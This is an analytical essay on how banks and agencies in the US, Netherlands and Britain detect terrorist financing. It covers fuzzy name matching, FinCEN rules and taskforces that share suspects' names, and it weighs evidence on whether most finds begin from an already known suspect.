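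Software can allow for this by measuring edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into another. "Mohamed" is at a distance of 1 from "Mohammed", which adds an *m*, and 3 from "Muhammad", which also replaces the *o* with *u* and the *e* with *a*. The bank sets a threshold, and the software reports every customer whose name is within that distance of the suspect's.

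Suppose a request names Mohamed Atta, but the suspect opened his account as Muhammad Atta. Suppose also that the 85 Mohamed Attas a bank official counted in New York City all use the same bank. The other customer counts in this table are invented.

| Changes allowed | Names that now match | Customers reported | Suspect found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mohamed Atta | 85 | No |
| 1 | also Mohammed Atta, Mohamed Attia | 400 | No |
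| 3 | also Muhammad Atta, Ahmed Atta | 1,200 | Yes |

The strict search reports 85 people, all of them wrong. The loosest finds the suspect along with 1,199 others.

The names also match in the wrong order. Mohamed Attia, who has a different surname, matches before the suspect, Muhammad Atta. Ahmed Atta, who has a different first name, is exactly as far from the name on the request as Muhammad Atta is. Edit distance works well for typing errors, but it treats every letter alike and doesn't account for how people write Arabic names.

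A better system would first convert all the usual spellings of Muhammad to a single form. It could then find the suspect without allowing any changes in spelling, which would exclude Ahmed Atta and Mohamed Attia. Every other Muhammad, Mohammed and Mohamed Atta would still match. The bank would also need similar rules for every other language whose names its customers might spell in more than one way.

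Partial names need a different method. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who helped to finance the 9/11 attacks, was also known as Ammar al Baluchi. A bank might have recorded him as just Abdul Aziz Ali. Software that compares names word by word could still match that to his full name, but it would also match every other Abdul Aziz Ali. No spelling rule will connect either version to Ammar al Baluchi, so the bank will miss him if the FBI searches only for that alias.

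### Why a date of birth helps so much

A date of birth can distinguish the suspect from other customers with similar names, which adjusting the threshold cannot do. If the 1,200 customers in the example were born at an even rate over 40 years, or about 14,600 days, there is about an 8% chance that any of the other 1,199 shares the suspect's exact date of birth. So if the bank finds one customer with a similar name and the right date, he is very probably the man on the request. If the FBI knows only his year of birth, about 30 of the 1,200 will fit.

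A bank can search for names loosely if it has a second detail to check, but that detail has to be correct in both the bank's records and the list of suspects. When the 9/11 hijackers opened their accounts, bank employees sometimes entered the customer's date of birth or visa number in the Social Security number field. A search of that field for a real Social Security number would have missed those accounts.

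Banks complain that the requests often contain too little identifying information. Eight organisations commented on the 314(a) programme in 2025, and six of them asked FinCEN to require as many identifiers as possible. One suggested that police should be required to supply the same details that banks must collect from new customers. This seems reasonable, but investigators in a terrorism case may have only a name and a rough age, and they may need the search most in such cases. Another organisation complained of frequent false matches, but FinCEN replied that the organisation had not given enough information to check this. The programme still has no published false-match rate.

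Banks face the same spelling problems when they screen customers and payments against OFAC's sanctions list, but their incentives are different. A bank can be fined for letting a listed person's payment through, while a false match only delays an innocent person's payment until an employee checks it. Banks therefore have good reason to set a loose matching threshold and accept the false matches.

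A sanctions list also provides less useful starting names than a 314(a) request for finding terrorist operatives. According to the 9/11 Commission staff, adding a name to the list was generally considered too cumbersome for that purpose. The list is also public, so a person on it knows not to open an account in his own name. A 314(a) request can name someone whom investigators began to suspect last week and who doesn't know he is a suspect.

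### Checking the reports that banks have already filed

Under Section 314(a), the government gives banks the names of suspects to search for. FinCEN and the FBI also check the reports they receive from banks against what they already know.

FinCEN's then director told Congress that the agency was receiving about 55,000 new filings a day, mostly SARs and reports of large cash transactions (*Testimony of Jennifer Shasky Calvery*, 2016). FinCEN searched them daily with automated "business rules", which looked for particular terms, people, organisations or patterns. It had more than 100 of these rules by about 2015, according to Banking Exchange's *Stopping funnels and other bad money movement*. The simplest checked filings for known criminals and terrorists, while the more complex ones combined many weighted features of a filing.

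The simplest rules are seeded, but a weighted rule can work without a seed. For example, it might pick out a young man who borrows heavily, empties his account and buys a one-way ticket to Turkey, even if no one already suspects him. But FinCEN can apply the rule to him only if a bank has filed a report about him, either because it noticed something odd or because it handled enough cash to trigger an automatic report.

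Rules that search for terms depend on how banks write their reports. FinCEN makes these searches easier by giving its warnings a key term for banks to include in any SAR they file in response. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* counted about 320 SARs connected to its alert on Hamas and about 30 connected to its advisory on terrorist groups backed by Iran.

The warnings draw on earlier reports. FinCEN (2025), for example, used bank filings, public reporting and information from law enforcement to write an advisory on ISIS financing. Like the older typologies, such a warning conveys knowledge of past cases, but a report that a bank files in response is still seedless unless the advisory names the customer or somebody linked to him.

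Banks respond to these warnings. They read FinCEN's May 2015 advisory on ISIS more than 34,000 times in less than a week, compared with the usual 3,000 times a month, and some filed SARs because of it.

### What the rules found

In a May 2015 speech reported in Banking Exchange's *How BSA reporting helps fight terrorism*, Shasky Calvery said the rules were producing more than 800 matches a month. A year later she told Congress 22 rules on ISIS alone were producing over 1,000 a month. FinCEN's analysts reviewed the matches and turned about 10% into reports for American agencies and foreign FIUs. At 55,000 filings a day, that is about one analytical report for every 16,000 filings.

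In 2015, FinCEN also sent more than 300 short "Flash Reports" on ISIS. Of these, 48% came from rules aimed at finding "previously unknown foreign terrorist fighters". At first sight, this is strong evidence against the claim that most finds began with a known suspect.

But a search that starts from a known terrorist, or seed, can still find a fighter unknown to the authorities. In the same testimony, Shasky Calvery described using payments for link analysis, starting from someone such as the attacker in a completed plot. A rule that looks for payments to or from that person could find people who have never appeared on a list. She did not say how many of the Flash Reports began this way and how many began with a pattern of behaviour alone.

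She also did not say how many of the people were actually fighters. FinCEN had received 354 favourable responses from 41 foreign FIUs in eight months, which suggests that some of them were using its work. But the responses covered both new leads and information that only supported existing investigations. The figures show that FinCEN could reduce a huge number of filings to a number its analysts could read, but they are much weaker evidence that it could find terrorists without a seed.

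### The FBI's copy of the data

The FBI can check bank reports against records that FinCEN may not have. *Statement of William J. Fox*, given to Congress in the mid-2000s, says that FinCEN was giving the FBI wholesale access to bank reports. The FBI loaded them into its Investigative Data Warehouse, where staff could search them together with the bureau's other information. An agent could then look up a suspect's phone number and find a bank report that included it.

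This kind of access now accounts for nearly all searches of the filings. In fiscal 2025, people using FinCEN's search tool ran 2.52 million searches, while agencies that had built the data into their own systems ran 61.38 million, or about 168,000 a day. Computers almost certainly ran most of the searches in that second group by comparing long lists of names and numbers, though FinCEN does not say so. It also does not publish the FBI's share or the number of checks against the terrorist watchlist.

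It does publish some of the results. In fiscal 2025, 279 subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme appeared in 636 SARs, compared with 409 subjects in 772 SARs the year before. These people were FBI subjects when the counts were made, but the figures do not show whether the FBI or the bank suspected them first.

The FBI also has people who read SARs. According to *Senate Banking Committee Hearing on AML Reform*, a summary by the securities-industry association SIFMA, an FBI official described review teams attached to all 94 US Attorneys' offices. Someone reading a SAR can notice a strange explanation that no rule would catch, but a team can read only a small part of what banks file.

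### How a vague report becomes a terrorism lead

The earlier example of the student shows how these checks can work. His bank could not explain the $9,000 wire from abroad, so it filed a SAR. The report lists his name, date of birth, address and phone number, and the account that sent the money. It doesn't mention terrorism, because the bank has no reason to suspect it. Nothing in the report would make an analyst pick it from the 4.8 million that arrive in a year.

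Now suppose that foreign police arrest a recruiter for a terrorist group and find the sender's account number on his phone. They pass the number to the FBI, whose software compares it with the bank filings and finds the SAR. The FBI now has the address of a man in the United States, previously unknown to it, who received $9,000 from one of the recruiter's contacts.

The match is more reliable than most name matches, since an account number identifies a single account. But it shows only that the money came from that account. The sender might be the student's uncle, who once sold the recruiter a car. The FBI would still have to find out what the payment was for.

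This find counts as seeded under the test of deleting every item tied to a suspect, because without the account number the SAR would have stayed in the database unread. But the find also depended on the bank's suspicion. If the bank had not filed the report, the FBI could have connected the foreign account number to the student only by asking banks to search for payments from that account.

A statistic that credits the whole find to the bank, or to the FBI, therefore leaves out the other's contribution. FinCEN (2016) similarly told bankers that their reports can provide the first tip in an investigation, which is the use most people expect, and can also identify unknown people and hidden accounts in an investigation that has already begun. FinCEN thought the second use was arguably broader.

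*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives similar evidence from a survey of investigators at six federal law enforcement agencies. Those who used bank reports said the reports were most often useful for identifying new subjects. However, the survey covered every kind of crime, and a new subject may be an associate of an existing one.

### Banks sharing their suspicions

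A customer who uses several banks can avoid attracting attention at any of them. Section 314(b) is meant to help with this by giving registered institutions legal protection when they share information to identify possible terrorism or money laundering. This sharing is voluntary, unlike the searches under Section 314(a).

Suppose our student has accounts at two banks and receives $9,000 from the same foreign sender at each. Either payment alone might be tuition money. If the first bank asks the second about him, both will learn that the explanation he gave covers only half of what he received. The second bank's search is seeded, because it is looking for a name it was given, but the seed came from the first bank's suspicion rather than a government list. In principle, banks could follow a network this way even if no intelligence agency knew about it.

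Banks have rarely reported terrorism after sharing information. In fiscal 2024, 48,223 SARs cited Section 314(b), and 62 were related to terrorism, or about one in 780. In fiscal 2025 the figures were over 65,480 and over 80, a slightly lower share. These counts do not show what led the banks to share information. Some may have been following up a subpoena or a news report, in which case the first lead would again have come from the government or the press.

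FinCEN encouraged wider use of the provision on 12 June 2026, in guidance aimed mainly at fraud. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, a law firm's summary, explains that a suspicion of fraud is now clearly enough for banks to share information, even if they haven't identified any money being laundered. They may share in real time and exchange alerts from their monitoring software. The SARs themselves remain secret, although banks can discuss one they plan to file together. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reinforced the guidance in a letter on 9 July, according to Sidley's *Beyond AML*.

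This could help banks notice terrorist cells that fund themselves through fraud. A bank may also warn other banks about a person without any reason to think that person is their customer, and those banks may add the warning to their monitoring systems. Together, these warnings would work much like a private watchlist. It would have some of the same faults as the government's lists, and no agency would have certified that there was credible evidence against the people on it.

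The information banks share doesn't have to include a name. Willkie (2026), another law firm's summary, lists examples of what they may share, including surveillance video, internet addresses, logins from distant places and groups of accounts with similar identifying details. If two accounts in different names had the same phone number or internet address, banks could connect them by comparing those details, even if both names were false.

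## Dutch and British police sharing suspects' names with banks

Dutch police have two ways of connecting a suspect with his payments. Usually they give banks no names, and the Dutch FIU compares the reports banks have filed with police records of suspects. In some terrorism cases, Dutch police, like British police, tell a few banks whom they are interested in and why. By contrast, an American bank that receives a name under Section 314(a) gets little beyond identifying details.

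### How an unusual transaction becomes a suspicious one

Dutch banks and other firms report *unusual* transactions, and the FIU decides which of them to declare *suspicious*. Some reports are automatic. For example, card companies must report every credit-card payment above €15,000. Others depend on judgment, because firms must also report any transaction they suspect is linked to crime or terrorism. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), firms filed 3.06 million reports in 2025, 40% of them based on suspicion.

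Suppose a bank reports a customer who has withdrawn €8,000 in cash for no obvious reason. The FIU checks whether investigators have registered him as a suspect. If they have, it can declare the withdrawal suspicious and pass it to the police, and since 2025 the team investigating him has received an automatic notification. If they haven't, the report will probably stay in the database as merely unusual.

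Bosma (2022) writes in *Banks as security actors* that many of these declarations rest on the automated match alone, without anyone researching the payment. A payment can therefore be declared suspicious solely because the police already suspected the customer. The table shows how the FIU's 2025 files began.

| Origin of the file | Files | Suspicious transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a registered suspect | 12,143 | 47,047 |
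| The FIU's own investigation | 2,537 | 37,545 |
| Request from investigators | 388 | 7,451 |
| Total | 15,068 | 92,043 |

Matches produced 81% of the files and 51% of the transactions. The FIU's own investigations can start from a search for a pattern, but they can also start from a lead, such as intelligence or a foreign request.

A match still requires a report, and the banks' suspicions seem to help produce matches. Reports based on a firm's own suspicion made up 40% of all reports but 88% of the matched transactions, which would make them about 11 times as likely to match as automatic ones. Foreign payments explain part of that gap. Payment processors file many of the automatic reports, and 90% of what they reported in 2025 had no connection with the Netherlands, so Dutch police would rarely know the people involved. Some banks may also have become suspicious because the police had already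 asked about the customer.

The FIU shared 272 files on terrorist financing in 2025, containing 2,505 suspicious transactions. It does not say how many of the files began with a match. They averaged nine transactions each, compared with four in matched files and 15 in files from the FIU's own investigations. The 272 may therefore be a mixture of the two kinds, though an average is weak evidence of that. One terrorism case began when a crypto exchange reported a customer for sending bitcoin to wallets with suspected links to terrorist organisations. Fiscal investigators arrested him in March 2025. The exchange reported him before they began investigating, but it probably started from wallet addresses that were already under suspicion.

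### Trying to write a rule for a foreign fighter

Bosma spent three months inside a major Dutch bank and interviewed people across the Dutch and British financial-crime sector. Most of the interviews quoted here date from 2018, when bank staff were mainly worried about people travelling to Syria to join Islamic State.

To write a monitoring rule, staff imagine what such a traveller would do. He might buy a plane ticket, withdraw cash in southern Turkey or have relatives send him money. Staff then express each step in terms that software can check, such as the country and the amount, and set a threshold for an alert. One analyst told Bosma about a search that covered every possibility the analyst could think of, including supporters who stayed at home. It produced between 20,000 and 22,000 hits. The bank could report two of them, about one in 10,000, and both were only suspicions.

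Official guidance did not help much. It lists signs such as a dormant account becoming active again or purchases at a survival shop, but a compliance officer pointed out that half the country buys outdoor equipment. A British bank built searches from a 2017 description of how foreign fighters prepare, travel and return, and got a huge number of false alarms. Another bank tried its software supplier's ready-made terrorist-financing scenario, which looked for small sums and signs of concealment. The bank gave up after two attempts because the scenario produced thousands of alerts and no indication that it worked.

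Bank staff could have reduced the number of alerts by setting stricter thresholds. In theory regulators allowed this, because they tell banks to concentrate on the biggest risks, which means accepting that some cases will be missed. But staff believed that nobody would forgive a bank for missing a terrorist, so they set their systems to flag more. One of them described drowning in the results.

Analysts were tempted to shorten the list by using religion and ethnicity. A bank may not record a customer's faith, but an analyst can guess it from a donation to a mosque. One analyst thought that banks looking for terrorists should go as far as the law allows, while another was wary of using such information even if it was the strongest predictor available. Staff also felt that their regulators made conflicting demands. The anti-money-laundering supervisor had asked one expert why the bank did not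 carry out an enhanced review of every Iranian customer, which would be hard to reconcile with privacy law. The problem came up again in February 2025, when NL Times reported on a leaked document showing that Rabobank, a large Dutch bank, had used discriminatory criteria in screening customers.

One bank tried machine learning. Its team collected a few dozen known cases from sources such as news reports and a sanctions list, but these were too few to train a model, so it added people who were within two transactions of a known case or lived at the same address as one. This gave the team more training labels but made them less reliable, since some of the added people had presumably only paid a suspect or lived with one.

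The team judged the model by how many reports it led the bank to file in a month. It did better than the ordinary rules on that measure, but this does not show that it found any terrorists. The bank stopped using the model in that form after consulting privacy experts and the Dutch data-protection authority, because the way the team had narrowed its search broke the rules on sensitive personal data.

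### The case for telling banks more

If banks cannot write a good rule on their own, the government might be able to help. Keatinge, who then ran the financial-crime centre at RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued this in *Identifying foreign terrorist fighters* in 2015. Like the 9/11 Commission staff, he thought banks lacked the information to recognise a terrorist's ordinary-looking payments. But governments had made banks responsible for spotting terrorists, and he wanted governments to supply the missing information.

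The staff had opposed sharing intelligence with banks, but Keatinge thought their view needed revisiting because banks' monitoring technology had improved so much since 2004. He asked mainly for "thematic rather than entity-level information", meaning patterns that banks could build into their software instead of the names of individuals. But he also wanted police and security agencies to share specific threat data, and he welcomed the new British taskforce, which would soon give banks suspects' names.

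Bosma's fieldwork is a fairly hard test of the request for themes, and the results were poor. The banks already knew about cash withdrawals in southern Turkey and accounts that became inactive, but still could not find the travellers among the tourists.

More detailed themes might do better. Keatinge quotes one from Tracfin, the French FIU, in which a man takes out several consumer loans using forged payslips, withdraws all the money in cash, buys trekking equipment and leaves his account almost empty. Far fewer customers would fit the whole sequence than any one part of it. But the loans come from several lenders, so each firm may see only part of the sequence, and a lender that noticed the forged payslips might suspect only fraud, as Marwan al Shehhi's bank did.

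### The Dutch Terrorist Financing Taskforce

In the first Dutch attempt to give banks suspects' names, the FIU, with the approval of the head of the police, set up a separate mailbox for the four main banks and gave them the names of four people. In June 2016 the public broadcaster reported that banks would receive the names of potential jihadists. Politicians asked what law allowed this, and the justice minister, Ard van der Steur, replied that the police chief's decision had not been a proper legal basis. The FIU asked the banks to destroy the names, and the minister said that any resulting reports would be destroyed too.

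The banks still wanted concrete leads. That October, ABN AMRO, one of the four, organised a lunch at a fraud film festival, where banks and public agencies discussed how to search for terrorist financing more effectively. When they met formally in May 2017, the organisers asked every participant to bring a privacy lawyer. In July, four banks, an insurer, the police, the public prosecutor, the FIU and the fiscal investigation service signed an agreement for a one-year pilot.

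Their legal basis was Article 20 of the Police Data Act, which the police chief had also relied on. It lets the police give information to outsiders to prevent or investigate crime, if there is a pressing need and a substantial public interest. This time, the government published an agreement setting out the taskforce's purpose, organisation and duration.

In Bosma's account, the process starts when a police team leader brings the name of a person or organisation and explains the case. If the case meets the conditions of Article 20, a team leader from the FIU takes over, so the bank analysts do not deal with the police directly. Each analyst checks whether the subject is a customer of their bank. If so, the analyst goes through the subject's payments and payment descriptions, and looks at who else lives at the same address. The analyst then decides whether any transaction is unusual enough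 to report to the FIU, which can declare it suspicious and send it to investigators.

Banks can refuse to file a report. In one case the FIU wanted one, but the bank's analyst refused because the transaction did not seem unusual enough. Banks insisted on keeping this freedom to protect customers from speculative police searches.

The analysts at first combined their data to map a suspect's network across several banks. They later learned that the law did not allow this and that they could exchange data only between two banks at a time. This makes link analysis harder, since a suspect's money may pass through three or four banks.

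In its first year the taskforce worked on 15 cases, and its private members filed 300 reports in response. The partners, assessing their own project, said the results exceeded their expectations, and in August 2019 they made the taskforce permanent.

The taskforce's work now also feeds into the Fintell Alliance, in which 14 FIU employees work with 40 vetted analysts from six banks. About half of the alliance's analyses start from cases that investigators refer, including the taskforce's, and the rest start with the FIU or a bank. In 2025 the alliance produced 373 files on all kinds of crime.

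FIU-the Netherlands describes a newer method in which analysts take the warning signs from one case and search bank and FIU data for similar cases. Its coordinator says the method is still at the trial-and-error stage. A pattern from a named suspect's case could lead to people nobody has named. The alliance also identified people with links to terrorist organisations when it analysed Dutch wholesalers importing goods from the Middle East, though the FIU does not say whether that analysis began with a name.

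A Dutch law on data-sharing partnerships came into force at the beginning of 2025. It gives the FIU a new legal basis for taking part in the Financial Expertise Centre, the public body that hosts the taskforce.

### The British taskforce

The Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) started around early 2015 and became permanent in April 2016. It covers financial crime in general. Its legal basis is Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which lets the National Crime Agency (NCA) share information to support its own work. Nobody had used the provision this way before, so the banks' lawyers had to satisfy themselves that doing so was legally sound. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the banks, reassured the banks by promising not to second-guess how they took part.

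Once a week, NCA officers present their cases to vetted bank staff, who return to their offices, search their records and send back what they find. The bank staff can ask the investigators questions directly. Police had been asking for little more than account and phone numbers, but once they explained what they were trying to find out, the banks could point them to other useful records, such as the IP addresses customers logged in from.

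Police and banks were at first reluctant to share names in terrorism cases, but began doing so after the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which 130 people died. After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, the banks received the attackers' names early and could look for their purchases, journeys and contacts. These searches traced attackers after the event rather than finding them beforehand, although they could uncover an accomplice planning another attack.

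By June 2020, JMLIT had supported more than 750 requests from investigators, and it said this work had contributed to over 210 arrests and the seizure or freezing of more than £56 million. Those totals cover every kind of financial crime, and they do not show how many of the arrests the police would have made without the banks.

### What a name adds, and what it can cost

Searching by name looks far more effective than searching by rule in the Dutch figures. Fifteen cases with shared names led to 300 reports, while the rule-based search for foreign fighters produced two from more than 20,000 hits. Some of this difference must be real, because a good intelligence lead narrows the search so much.

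But knowing that the police suspect a customer also changes what a bank considers unusual. A cash withdrawal in Istanbul means little until the analyst hears that the police think the customer is on his way to Syria. The bank may well then report the withdrawal even if the police are wrong about him. The 300 reports therefore show that banks report more when the police give them names, but not how often the police suspected the right people.

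There is better evidence that searching from a name can identify new people, though most of it comes from outside terrorism. The FIU says its matched files regularly reveal assets investigators did not know about, or financial ties to people not previously known to them. In 2025 it spent a week examining payments linked to people a Dutch intelligence body had singled out in connection with violent crime. This produced 13 new files and identified several previously unknown people, including sellers of illegal fireworks. A bank analyst who checks a terrorism suspect's payments and housemates does much the same thing.

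This sharing harms people whom the police name wrongly. They may not be official suspects, but their bank now knows that the police connect them with terrorism. The bank has little reason to keep a customer who may bring in hardly any income and could expose it to a fine or a scandal. Banks already close the accounts of customers they consider too risky, a practice known as de-risking, and charities are among those that have struggled to open or keep accounts.

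Keatinge repeats the 9/11 Commission staff's warning about this, although he argues for more sharing. The head of the NCA said in 2015 that he expected legal challenges from customers angry that the authorities had received details of their finances. A large taskforce could make the harm worse. JMLIT's members had 93% of the British retail banking market in 2018, so a customer they all dropped would have few other banks to turn to. In their reported results, the two taskforces counted reports, arrests and seizures but not named customers who turned out to be innocent, so outsiders cannot tell from these results how often sharing a name leads to an innocent person losing an account.

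Searching without names also does harm. The search that led to two reports also picked out some 20,000 other customers, nearly all of them presumably innocent. Each lost less privacy than a named suspect does, but there were far more of them. A rule that relies on Turkish travel or donations to mosques will also mainly affect particular communities. Sharing names seems the better trade-off, as long as the police choose the names carefully and banks do not close an account merely because the police have asked about it.

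Police could also reduce the harm by telling fewer banks. Keatinge describes Ma3tch, a system for European FIUs that converts names into anonymised filters. One FIU can use the filters to check whether another has registered the same person, without either revealing the name. It can then make a formal request only if there is a match. If police and banks used something similar, only the suspect's own bank would need to learn that he was a suspect. That bank could still close his account, but the others would have no reason to refuse him a new one.

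### European rules from July 2027

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation includes rules on information-sharing partnerships, but it does not apply until 10 July 2027. For now, the Dutch taskforce depends on Dutch law. FIU-the Netherlands expects the regulation to give it more opportunities to exchange information and to analyse it jointly with others. Britain has left the EU, so the regulation will not govern JMLIT.

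The wider European package will also let the FIU suspend transactions, a power that Dutch law was due to introduce early, in July 2026. This could stop money before it reaches a terrorist, but it could also block an innocent person's payment before any court has considered the evidence. The package will also require statistics on what investigators do with the FIU's files. If those statistics separate terrorism from other crime, and matched files from the rest, they could show how often a match leads to a case, which the current counts of files and transactions cannot show.

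## How often a bank's own suspicion came first

In fiscal 2024, 409 subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme appeared in SARs, and 214 appeared in banks' automatic reports of large cash transactions. According to FinCEN, 16.2% of the programme's active investigations were linked to either kind of report. The share was 32% for complex financial crime and 40% for the FBI's work on organised drug crime. Terrorism had the lowest share of the five programmes FinCEN lists.

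A link between a bank's report and an FBI case doesn't show which came first. The report may have led the FBI to open the case, an FBI subpoena may have prompted the report, or the report may have sat unread until an informant named the customer. All three possibilities count equally towards the 16.2%.

About five in six terrorism investigations had no linked report, so a bank's report probably didn't start them. The share that a bank's suspicion did start is probably well below the remaining 16.2%, because some of the links are to automatic cash reports and some of the SARs must have followed the investigation. But FinCEN doesn't say whether the percentage includes reports from earlier years. If it excludes them, it would miss an investigation that began with a SAR in 2021.

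The tax investigators mentioned earlier had roughly one investigation that originated from a bank filing for every eight cases with a filing on the main subject. If the same ratio held for the FBI, bank filings would have started about 2% of its terrorism investigations. This is only a guess, since tax cases are very different from terrorism cases.

### What first drew attention to terrorists

Another approach is to take known terrorism cases and work out how each one began. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011; results first published in 2010) did this for 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, using news reports, legal records and public databases. Attackers carried out 18 of the plots, and the authorities foiled the other 68.

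In 29 of the foiled plots, the first clue was a report of the plot itself. Typically, a member of the public told the police, or a would-be terrorist tried to recruit an informant or undercover agent. Another 17 plots were discovered through links to known terrorists or earlier terrorist activity, 12 through ordinary criminal investigations, and 10 through suspicious behaviour such as paramilitary training.

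The study has no category for bank reports. It often mentions "SARs", but there the abbreviation covers police reports, emergency calls and tips from the public. Police uncovered six plots while investigating crimes such as theft or counterfeiting, which terrorists sometimes commit to prepare for an attack. A bank's suspicion might have prompted some of these investigations, but even all six would make up only 9% of the foiled plots.

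In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) reached a similar conclusion about unsuccessful attacks on the United States. Agencies usually stopped a plot because they had obtained precise information about it, and seldom because a skilled analyst had connected faint clues.

This is a problem for supporters of watchlists as well as profiling. Strom and colleagues found that a match between the suspect and another terrorism investigation or an intelligence database persuaded the authorities to open a full investigation in only three of the 68 plots. They accept that public sources must understate the number of such matches. Still, the investigators' first lead usually seems to have come from someone who talked, and they could have searched bank records for the suspect only after that.

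*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014), from the New America Foundation, a think tank, used court records and news stories to identify what started the investigations into 225 people. US authorities had charged them with terrorism since the 2001 attacks, or they had died before they could be charged. All were linked to, or inspired by, al-Qaeda or similar groups. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, is a judgement about where a bank's report might be hidden.

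| How the investigation began | People | Might a bank's report be behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or community | 40 | No |
| Informant | 36 | Unlikely |
| Tip about suspicious activity from someone else | 19 | Yes |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or others | 18 | Unlikely |
| Surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 | No |
| Routine law enforcement | 12 | Possibly |
| Suspect publicised his own extremism | 9 | No |
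| Violence came before any investigation | 12 | No |
| Unclear | 62 | Possibly |

The rows marked "yes" or "possibly" contain 93 people. Even if a bank's report had started every one of their cases, that would be 44% of the cases in which the authorities acted before any violence. The real share must be far lower, because the 19 tips about suspicious activity came from all sorts of people and the 62 unclear cases could have begun in any of the ways listed.

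The study counts people rather than investigations, so one case can look like several. Four of the 17 people in the NSA row, for example, were defendants in the same case. The study also leaves out Hamas and Hezbollah, large movements that need far more money than a small cell, so a bank might have more to notice. The study's conclusions about the NSA drew criticism, and a writer for Lawfare, a national-security law site, called the study "fatally flawed". For the question of who came first, the main weakness is that the origin of more than a quarter of the cases is unknown.

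### What European cells' finances suggest

Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, studied the 40 cells behind 49 well-documented plots between 1994 and 2013. She used court documents and media reports to record how each cell raised, moved and spent its money. Her figures show which cells attacked before anyone stopped them, but not how the authorities discovered the cells.

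About 10 of the 19 cells that paid for everything themselves carried out their plots (53%), compared with about 4 of the 19 that received outside money (21%). Oftedal thinks this is partly because self-financed cells have no financial connection to known terrorists. That would fit the claim that investigators mostly find terrorists by starting from someone they already suspect. But the self-financed cells also tended to be smaller and to plan cheaper, simpler attacks, so they might have been harder to catch even if nobody had looked at their money. With so few cells, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

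In theory, a cell that funds itself through fraud should give a bank more to notice. Oftedal found that cells with criminal income carried out their plots just as often as other cells did, so their crimes don't seem to have exposed them. But her result is weak evidence about fraud, because much of this crime was theft, robbery and illicit trade in goods such as drugs, which brings in cash and may never involve a bank.

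### Does the evidence support "most"?

Neither the FBI's figures nor any of these studies separates seeded finds from seedless ones. *Tracking Transnational Terrorist Resourcing Nodes and Networks*, by Leuprecht, Cockfield and colleagues, does not either. Its five-stage model, which covers 32 cases, follows the money from when it is raised to its final purpose, and none of the stages concerns how the authorities discovered the case. Leuprecht and colleagues complain that data on terrorist financing are scarce and hard to check. Even the data behind Gordon's study of American prosecutions are not public.

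The evidence also doesn't directly test the claim that most finds in financial data started from a known suspect. The studies of first clues cover terrorism cases of every kind. They suggest that a bank's own suspicion rarely started a case, but they don't count how often investigators began with a suspect and found someone new in his bank records. That number might also be small. If banks' own suspicions had led to ten terrorists and searches from known suspects had led to five, the claim would be wrong, and both numbers would be hard to notice among hundreds of cases.

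The evidence therefore supports the claim that in most terrorism cases the first lead came from outside the banks. Most finds in financial data probably also started from an outside lead, since a good lead narrows the search so much, but these studies include no count of them.

### Cases where a bank might have come first

A clear counterexample to the claim would be a case that a firm reported before any investigation began and found without a watchlist or other outside lead. FinCEN's reports on "previously unknown" ISIS fighters may include some, but FinCEN didn't publish the cases. The Dutch crypto exchange filed its report before the investigation, but probably had such a lead.

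One of Oftedal's cases shows how little a bank may have to go on. In December 2010, police arrested the members of a Swedish cell who were planning to attack the offices of *Jyllands-Posten*, a Danish newspaper. That July, one member had used Western Union to send 10,000 kronor (about $1,300) to Pakistan, where the cell's leader was staying. He addressed it to someone else because the leader had lost his identity papers. On 27 and 28 December, another member withdrew 10,000 kronor from his own account and 13,600 from a friend's, using five cash machines. The men drove to Copenhagen on the 28th.

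The July transfer looked ordinary, since many people in Sweden send money to Pakistan. But the receipt had a phone number beside the recipient's name, and Pakistani police knew that terrorist organisations used that number. With a list of such numbers, Western Union could have picked out the transfer five months before the planned attack. The cash withdrawals were more unusual and might have set off an alert without a list, but an analyst would have had only hours to act on it. In any case, the security services had been watching the men for months.

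Oftedal thinks emptying an account may be a sign that an attack is close, and mentions a woman who repaid her student loan on the day she tried to kill a British MP. But Oftedal suggests using this sign for people already suspected of terrorism. Many customers pay off loans or empty accounts for innocent reasons, so a bank could do little with the sign when a customer isn't already a suspect.

One American financing case also began with a phone number. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, gave $8,500 to al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, in 2007 and 2008. According to Bergen and colleagues, the NSA told the FBI in October 2007 that a San Diego number had been in contact with somebody linked to an al-Qaeda branch. The FBI began tapping Moalin's phone two months later. A bank would have struggled to tell payments of this size from money sent to relatives.

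Banks sometimes approach the police without waiting for a request. Several British financial institutions contacted terrorist-finance investigators after the Westminster Bridge attack of 2017, but by then the attacker's name was known (ACAMS, 2021). Wolf (2021), in *US banks still vulnerable to terror finance 20 years after 9/11*, quotes Small, the compliance head mentioned earlier, as saying that after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, US banks went back through their transactions once names became public, and that he was sure they had filed SARs. Those reports would link banks to suspects in the official data even though the names came from the news.

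### Why known suspects dominate the record

Police are more likely to follow up a report if they already suspect the person in it. This alone could make seedless detection look worse than it is. Suppose banks report 10,000 customers, and the police already suspect 100 of them. Ten of those 100 are terrorists, and so are ten of the other 9,900. Suppose also that the police identify every terrorist whose report they read carefully. They carefully read all the reports on their suspects and 1% of the rest, so they find all ten terrorists among their suspects but, on average, only 0.1 of the other ten. About 99% of the terrorists they find were already suspects, although half of the terrorists in the reports were not.

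The police in this example are using their time sensibly, because one in ten of the reports on suspects concerns a terrorist, compared with one in 990 of the others. But their successes can't show how many terrorists the banks had noticed, because the police never read most of the reports.

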